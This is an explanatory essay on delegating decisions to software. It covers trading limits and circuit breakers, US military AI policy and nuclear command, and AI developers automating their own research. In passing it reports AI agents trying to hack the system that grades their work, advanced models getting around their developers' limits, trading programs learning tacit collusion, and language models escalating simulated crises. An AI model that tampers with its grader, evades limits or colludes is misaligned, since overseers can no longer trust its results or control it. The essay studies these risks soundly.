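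Software handles ordinary orders alone, and people decide only whether to send the few it blocks. Under RTS 6, a firm may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk staff must verify the order, and a named person must authorise it.

Without a rule, competition would have pushed brokers to drop these checks. Each one takes a little time, and some brokers used to let high-speed traders send orders under the broker's name with no checks, a practice known as naked access. A broker that insisted on checking would have lost those customers to one that did not. Rule 15c3-5 ended the practice for every broker at once, so no broker lost business by complying.

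The checks compare a price, a quantity or a count with a number that someone chose in advance, which software can do well before the trade loses its value. They don't test whether the pension fund should sell.

### When the whole market stops

Broker checks cover one firm's orders, but thousands of individually acceptable orders can together cause a crash. American exchanges have therefore also limited price movements since 2013. For a large company's shares, trades must usually stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

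Other limits, known as circuit breakers, stop trading in every share when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges apply these halts together, because sellers would otherwise move to whichever exchange stayed open.

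These rules are largely a response to the events of 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund used software that afternoon to sell 75,000 contracts that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The software was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though a similar one had once taken the fund more than five hours.

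High-speed firms bought many of the contracts and then resold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's software counted this trading as volume and sold faster. Prices in this market fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

An automatic limit on CME Group's futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's software kept selling for another five minutes. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return. The company has an interest in saying so, and prices might have turned anyway, but the timing supports its explanation.

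Individual shares had no such common limit. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause after a sudden fall, and when they all paused, few buyers were left. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, CNNMoney (2010) reports, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in value. That fall would have stopped trading under today's 7% threshold, but the market-wide halts of the time required larger falls, and Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that none took effect.

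Afterwards, the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. CME cancelled none, its executive chairman said in written testimony to the Senate (Duffy, 2010). Both markets fell on the same bad news and wave of selling, so this comparison is fairer than most. It suggests that a pause works better when it applies to everyone than when each firm withdraws by itself.

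### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares when it lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one of eight servers, where a technician had forgotten to install new code. The new code reused a switch that once turned on an old trading program, and the eighth server still had that program. Knight had moved the part that signalled to the program when an order was complete, so the program kept trading.

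Over 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started the old program there too.

Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight, but the firm had not followed it properly. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight was building up positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped it almost at once. Staff could have intervened even earlier, because the system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

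The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. That is under 3% of what the accident cost. The trading loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and a rival merged with it the next year. It was in Knight's own interest to link its limit to its trading system, but it still hadn't done so a year after the rule took effect. A firm that has had no disaster may not notice that a control is missing, so regulators need to test controls as well as require them.

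### Limits that worked, and some that were missing

Citigroup's controls partly contained a trading error in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the figure in the wrong box and created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to software that split it into pieces and sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%.

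The trader had a chance to catch this mistake, but clicked past a warning of 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader's approval was as nominal as that of the Patriot battery's operator. A hard limit that rejected any basket above, say, $10 billion would not have depended on anyone's attention. British regulators, who fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, criticised the lack of such a limit.

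The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and the United States. Shares fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time all trading stopped for 15 minutes. The fall did not reach 13% before the close on any of these days. The halts didn't end the decline, and the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March. But investors were reacting to real news, and a halt is meant to give them time to think, not to hold up prices. In 2021, a group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four days and concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

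Too many separate pauses can cause trouble of their own. On 24 August 2015, the most traded contract on the S&P 500 hit its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. When the stock market opened, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some funds hold shares in hundreds of companies, and traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of those shares were paused. Several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

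Cryptocurrency markets have no mechanism that halts trading on all platforms at once. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell sharply. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. When a borrower's deposit no longer covers the possible loss, the trading platform's software automatically sells the borrower's holdings. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way within a day, a record.

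Those automatic sales were themselves a limit, because they protected each platform from customers who couldn't repay. But every sale pushed prices down and brought other borrowers to their own limits. A control that protects one firm can therefore increase the harm to everyone else. It's uncertain whether a common halt would have helped, because these markets run day and night on platforms in many countries, and traders could have kept selling wherever trading continued.

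### Selling before the door closes

A halt can also cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour and trading stopped. About two minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening, after four days of trading.

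Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. The economists Hui Chen, Jiang Wang and colleagues modeled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, some investors have borrowed to buy shares and would be unable to reduce their risk during a halt. They sell as the market approaches the threshold that triggers one. Their selling lowers prices, makes them more volatile and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold than it would be on the same news without a circuit breaker.

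China's thresholds probably made this worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, it takes a further six points to trigger the second halt and thirteen to close the market. The 2021 review of the March 2020 halts found little sign of a rush as prices neared 7%. But the two countries' markets differed in many other ways, including the share of trading done by private individuals, so the gap between thresholds may not fully explain the difference.

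### Trading agents that learn

These limits apply to any order, whether a fixed rule or an AI system produced it, but regulators have begun to worry about software that chooses its own strategy. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on a few similar models and so buy and sell together. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, added a discussion of AI agents to its 2026 oversight report, citing agents that act without a person's approval, go beyond what their user intended, or reach decisions through too many steps for anyone to trace.

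Existing rules cover some of this. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order, and a broker's credit limit applies equally to a careless trader and an agent that exceeds its instructions. Similar behaviour among agents is harder to catch because each order may be within its limits. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how agents in most electronic markets see the same prices, trading history and public information. A market-wide halt would interrupt a rush by such agents, but only after prices had moved.

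Limits help least against software that learns to keep prices unfair. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations that trading programs could learn, without communicating, to trade less aggressively against each other and share the extra profit. Like the German petrol stations' software, such programs would never submit an absurd price or an enormous order, so the checks would not block anything they did.

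### Smaller losses, more delegation

In the earlier example of two retailers, suppose g and l are both 20, and limits cut the delegator's own loss from 5 to 2 and the harm to each firm from 10 to 2.

| Situation | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| Lone delegator | 55 | 66 |
| Lone holdout | 20 | 28 |
| Both delegate | 25 | 44 |

Both firms still delegate, but each ends up with 44 instead of 25, recovering 19 of the 25 it had lost. Roughly the same thing happened in trading, where firms kept their software, accidents became smaller, and regulators didn't have to win an argument about whether people should make the decisions.

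The limits also make it harder to go back, because the penalty needed to keep both firms waiting rises from just over 5 to just over 16.

Limits can even start a race that would not otherwise have happened. If g and l are both 10, then without limits the danger of delegating keeps both firms waiting, and each earns 50. With limits, a firm that delegates alone earns 56. Its rival would earn 38 by waiting and 44 by following, so both delegate and each earns 44, which is 6 less than before.

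Whether limits help therefore depends on what firms would have done without them. Stock trading was already automated when regulators set most of these limits, so the limits could do little to make firms less cautious. Boards mostly still decide on takeovers themselves, and a rule that made it safer to let software decide could persuade them to hand over those decisions. The example leaves out everyone except the firms. Investors gained from cheaper trading, and a regulator might accept automated takeovers if customers had as much to gain from them.

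### Whether a merger could have a circuit breaker

Trading limits work for three reasons. Software can measure losses in money within seconds and check them against a preset limit. Everyone who uses the market must follow the same rules, so nobody gains by skipping the checks. And exchanges can halt trading, or even cancel trades, without doing much harm.

| Feature | Share trade | Merger | War plan | Research direction |
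|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss appears in money within seconds | Yes | In money, but over years | No | Seldom in money, and over years |
| One rule binds everyone | Yes, on regulated markets | Partly | No | Only within one country, if at all |
| Everyone can stop | Yes | Until the deal is complete | Only if the enemy stops too | Only if rivals stop too |

Among high-value decisions that are hard to check, mergers come closest to having the kind of limits that trading has. Many countries have takeover rules that bind every bidder for a listed company, and large deals often need a competition authority's approval, which gives everyone time to stop. A price collar would be easy to write. Software could, for instance, be barred from bidding more than 50% above the target's share price or spending more than a tenth of the company's value in a year. That would stop it from paying ten times what a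 shop chain was worth, which a board's vote might also prevent. But it wouldn't stop the software from paying a fair price for the wrong company, and no alert could catch that mistake within five seconds.

A retailer might also need decades to learn whether 50% was the right figure for the collar. A broker whose size limit is too tight finds out within a day, because the limit blocks good orders.

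War plans have none of the three features. A command system can cap how many missiles it fires in an hour, which would slow the kind of exchange that could lead to a flash war. But losses in war have no common unit, and only the two sides could agree to a halt. A side that caps its fire alone may lose the battle, just as brokers that ran checks before Rule 15c3-5 lost their fastest customers.

A laboratory that lets software choose its research could cap the money or computing power that goes into any project before a person looks at it, and software could enforce the cap instantly. The cap would control spending, but the greater losses would come from never trying a better project or from making a discovery that turns out to be dangerous, and neither loss appears in the accounts. Nobody can withdraw a discovery once other people know about it, whereas the exchanges were able to cancel 20,000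 trades on the evening of the flash crash.

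## Armed forces and agreements to keep people deciding

A stock market regulator can impose the same limits on every broker, but no regulator can do that to states. A government that wants people to make its military decisions therefore depends on its own rules and on what its rivals do. Most of the public evidence on how rivalry has affected those rules comes from the United States, which publishes far more about its armed forces' use of AI than China or Russia does.

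### What the Pentagon changed in January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior officials a memorandum on a new AI strategy, in which he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He didn't define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what people intend.

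Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. His claim would be wrong if American forces could wait and catch up cheaply.

The memorandum changed how quickly the department adopts AI and how easily anyone inside it can object, but it did not give AI authority to use force. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. Officials must measure projects' speed, use and effect on missions, but Hegseth did not ask them to measure how often the software is wrong. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

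One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents are, at least officially, only advisers. But a campaign plan is a strategic decision that nobody can properly check before the fighting starts, so the project already brings AI into the kind of decision that a cautious approach would leave until last.

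U.S. policy became somewhat more careful in June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June that still called for faster adoption but also required rigorous testing of AI used in national security. He attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around the limits their developers set. The rivalry with China had not eased, so fear of software failures can influence a government even while it believes it is in a race.

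### Recommending a target and choosing one

Maven, the US military's best-known AI system, began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone footage. It now combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and suggests targets to commanders. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

A recommendation becomes a decision to strike only when someone with authority accepts it, and the Pentagon says people keep that authority. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Pentagon officials told Bloomberg the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

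The volume of recommendations can weaken that authority without any change in the rules. In an invented example, 20 officers work 12 hours a day and divide 600 suggested targets among them, which allows 24 minutes for each target. If 5% of the suggestions are wrong and the officers catch 80% of those, six mistakes a day get through. If the software then suggests 6,000 targets a day, the officers have 2.4 minutes for each. If they now catch only 20% of the mistakes, 240 get through. Uncaught mistakes have risen fortyfold while targets have risen tenfold, although an officer still approves every strike.

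Most of this harm would fall on people in the enemy's country. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an Iranian school beside a naval base in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. To find out whether software contributed to a strike like that, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended and what the approving officer checked.

In April 2026 the US military changed its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures its forces use to decide what to fire at, without announcing it publicly. Bloomberg found that the new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems in which people initiate them. The doctrine also warns that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it recognises serious moral and legal problems with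 relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition influences military planning, because the doctrine gives rivals' progress as a reason to delegate. But "may require" describes a possible future and doesn't show that any adversary has delegated. A Chinese planner could read the sentence as a warning that the United States will delegate if China does so first, or as a sign that it is already preparing to.

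### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, with its latest known update in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

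That standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon find the targets itself.

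The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, which the Department of Defense requires before anyone develops or fields an autonomous weapon that isn't exempt. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so they apply where the pressure to act quickly is strong. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), though they include some of the fastest forms of attack and defence.

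Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a provision that lets high-ranking officials waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An armed force losing a war would be most likely to claim such a need, so the review is most likely to be waived when competitive pressure is greatest. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Developers may have avoided proposing weapons that would need it, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build.

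Congress later required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. This lets Congress object, but only after the waiver has taken effect.

The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that a June memorandum ordered officials to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026.

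Even a strict version would leave much uncovered. Maven is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person must still accept its recommendations. Software that drafts a war plan isn't one either. The directive concerns individual weapons, so it restrains decisions about particular targets much more than it restrains the strategic decisions that the cautious order leaves until last.

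### A supplier that set limits

During contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Klare reports that Hegseth said only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. In September the dispute was still before a federal court, and many federal agencies were still using Claude.

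The January strategy had already made such limits hard to keep. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Since US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, a developer that accepted those terms would depend on the Pentagon to keep the directive's restrictions.

If one developer refuses a use that its competitors accept, it loses the contract and the armed forces still get much the same capability. Anthropic was in this position. A limit shared by every developer would avoid the problem, just as the rule against unchecked orders kept careful brokers from losing customers. The "any lawful use" term also applies to every supplier, but it has the opposite effect because it excludes those that insist on a limit.

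Hegseth has a reasonable case on who should decide. Elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, whereas companies don't, and commanders can't easily plan around software whose supplier may object to an operation. But an argument about who should set the limits doesn't show that the limits Anthropic wanted were unwise, or that the Pentagon had planned to cross them.

### Ten projects and a planned command

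A rare look at how military teams follow their own guidelines came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a report of 14 October 2026, it surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives these counts:

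| What officials told the GAO | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are non-binding guidance on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow them, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among 300, and identifying a risk can be a sign of careful work.

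The division that helps teams apply the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of those positions by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the others. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October. The survey can't show that rivalry caused any of this, since offices are often short of staff for ordinary reasons. Still, a department that treats speed as decisive has little reason to make filling these vacancies a priority.

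On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the planners wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if it doesn't pass legislation.

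The command's name doesn't show how much its machines will decide. Unmanned aircraft and boats can have remote pilots, and the command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable systems. But Horowitz's theory of military innovation suggests that a lasting advantage depends more on new careers, training and command structures than on buying equipment. The planners set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructions to the services on career fields in robotics. If the reorganisation succeeds, removing the remaining human approvals would be a much smaller step than the reorganisation itself, and a rival might not see it happen.

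### What is known about China and Russia

Since 2018, China has called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its proposed definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that would evolve by themselves, among other features. A weapon that a commander could call off would probably fall outside it.

There is less public information about what Chinese forces do. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is one analyst's assessment, but the aim is much the same as in Hegseth's memorandum, so each side can cite the other as its reason to hurry.

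Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. Its war with Ukraine shows another pressure to delegate. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have fielded drones whose software steers the last part of the flight to a target the pilot has chosen. Russia also began flying drones connected to their pilots by long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't interrupt. The cables limit a drone's range and movement, but they show that an armed force can sometimes respond to a rival without giving software more authority.

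### What governments have agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of government experts. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, which asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views. The United States was among the 152 countries that voted in favour. Russia was among the four that voted against, and China was among the eleven that abstained.

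António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called that year for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he was still arguing that autonomous weapons were politically unacceptable and that countries must ban them, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The two largest rivals, the United States and China, have agreed more on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary included the same point. Neither government defined human control, and it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks.

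Congress put a related principle into law the following month. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to take positive action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hegseth's board can't waive this, because it can waive only requirements that aren't set by statute. But the provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. It also applies to the steps after the president's decision, so it doesn't keep AI from shaping the warnings and options the president sees.

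The newest understanding reaches beyond nuclear weapons, but its content is uncertain. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described on CNBC what they had agreed about "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records three versions of it:

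- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first of these rules covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, but seems to allow software to make the decision as long as a person is somehow involved. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so software could choose targets once the operation had begun. All three would allow a person to approve decisions in name only.

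China's public account is less specific. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 19 November that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Its report did not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

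Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also make "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. The two governments have made more definite plans to share information. Before the summit, Bessent said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert about an accident could stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack, even if neither had promised to delegate fewer decisions to AI.

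Russia has joined neither understanding on human control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes four points, none of which include AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

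| Understanding | What it covers | Whose account | Written text | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House, echoed by China | Each government's own summary | None announced |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, perhaps only major ones | Bessent | None released | None announced |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, 2026 | Nuclear war and nuclear risks, with nothing on AI | All three governments | Joint declaration | None announced |

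Bessent said the new understanding had nothing to do with competition and would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. He may be right, because major operations take days or weeks to prepare and a leader can approve one without delaying it. But a promise that requires no sacrifice from either side is weak evidence that they could keep one that does, such as a promise to have people approve each target. Liao similarly warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

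### Fear of nuclear error

Nuclear decisions may be easier to keep with people because a mistake would be catastrophic for the country that made it. Suppose a country's warning system raises one serious false alarm every ten years and an automatic launch system would mistake one in a hundred of them for a real attack. The chance of an accidental nuclear war would be 0.1% a year, or about 5% over fifty years. If a rival had the same system, the combined chance would be nearly 10%.

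Each country would suffer about as much from its rival's error as from its own, so each government has a reason to want the other's safeguards to work, whereas a company usually gains when its rival's software fails. Automation also offers little to a country whose forces could survive a first strike. As in the version of the two-firm example where the danger of delegating outweighs any advantage, neither side delegates, and a promise not to delegate can hold without verification.

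This probably helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, when countries had failed for years to agree on autonomous weapons. But it also suggests that their statement did little to restrain either government, since both already had good reasons to leave that decision to people.

### Minutes to decide

The argument weakens when leaders have little time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, while one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Suppose detecting a launch takes 5 minutes, staff need 10 minutes to check the warning, and ordering and launching a response takes another 5. Software might cut the check to 2 minutes.

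| Missile's flight time | Leader's time to decide if staff check the warning | Leader's time to decide if software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 15 minutes | None | 3 minutes |

Software that only checks the warning gives the leader more time in both cases. But a leader with three minutes can hardly question the software's conclusion, so the approval could be nominal even if the government followed the exact wording of the 2024 promise. A promise that people would also control the steps that inform a nuclear decision would cover this case better. The United States, Britain and France made such a promise in 2022, but China and Russia did not join them.

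A state that fears for the survival of its forces or leaders may delegate decisions to machines despite the danger. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, once officials activated it, the system would check for signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the high command, but a small crew in a bunker would still have to launch. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure on leaders to respond to an uncertain warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. Partial automation therefore doesn't always shorten the time people have to decide.

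North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike. North Korea has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and good reason to fear that a first strike would kill its leadership. This fits Horowitz's view that vulnerable states are more likely to automate. India and Pakistan have less than ten minutes' warning of each other's missiles. None of the three countries joined the American, Chinese and Russian statements.

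Changes in China's nuclear forces could either ease or increase the pressure to decide quickly. In 2024, Asia Financial reported that the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, up from about 500, and to keep many of them at higher readiness. A larger force and regular submarine patrols make some weapons more likely to survive a first strike, so Chinese leaders could wait longer before deciding whether to launch. Higher readiness lets China launch sooner, and American leaders who expected that might feel they had less time to decide.

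Conventional fighting could also lead to a nuclear crisis that leaders had not chosen, if automated forces escalated as they would in a flash war, or as language models often did in Payne's simulated crises. A government that kept AI out of the launch decision could still face that decision because its other software had just escalated the fighting.

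## AI developers that hand research decisions to their own systems

Companies that develop AI have more reason than retailers or armed forces to let it make their decisions. They can use the strongest systems first, and their rivals are close behind. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. By the usual formula for such rankings, a 25-point lead means people would prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time.

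A developer that delegates research may get a better AI system, which can then do more of the research, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. A retailer that delegates takeovers gets, at best, a better chain of shops. Recursive self-improvement could keep a developer that delegates early ahead of its rivals, although open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

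### Research that people can check, and research they can't

| Research decision | How to check it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code work? | Run the tests | Minutes |
| Does this change make training faster? | Measure the speed before and after | Hours or days |
| Which experiment should come next? | Run it, and perhaps the alternative too | Days or weeks |
| Which direction should get most of the computing power? | Compare it with directions nobody took | Years, if ever |
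| Is the new model safe enough to help build the next one? | Look for faults, without being able to prove there are none | Perhaps not until it does harm |

AI does well on tasks where its answer can be compared with a known one. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

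Even an easy check works only if the software can't tamper with it. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded their work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A good score from such agents could mean that they did the task or that they tampered with the grader.

Delegating only the checkable work can also shift a company's research toward capabilities without anyone deciding that it should. Speed is easier to measure than safety, so agents that each pursue a measurable gain will probably do more to make models capable than to make them safe. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on safety, but that depends on finding safety problems whose solutions somebody can test.

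### How much the companies have handed over

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The label covers work that people still supervise, and the measure depends partly on Anthropic's own models, which produced the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But six months of growth from almost zero is consistent with many other outcomes.

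On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work agents are given, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

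OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write. So far OpenAI has followed the cautious order in its own research, handing over coding first and leaving research direction for last.

The company may have kept people in charge of research direction out of caution, or because its agents aren't yet good enough at planning. A cautious company would keep people in charge after its systems improved, but if people decide only because they are still better at it, the arrangement will end when they no longer are.

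That time may be getting closer for small choices. A gentic.news summary of Anthropic's research reports that the company's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher had in 51% of cases in November 2025, and that the figure was 64% by April 2026. By the formula used earlier for takeovers, an edge that large would show up after about 100 choices, which a laboratory makes in days. A company makes choices of direction only a few times a year, so nobody can build such a record for them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expects people to have to decide between 2027 and 2030 how far AI may direct its own development, according to Qubit's *Megnyomnád a gombot, ami bekapcsolja az önfejlesztő mesterséges intelligenciát?* (2025).

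### Has the pace doubled?

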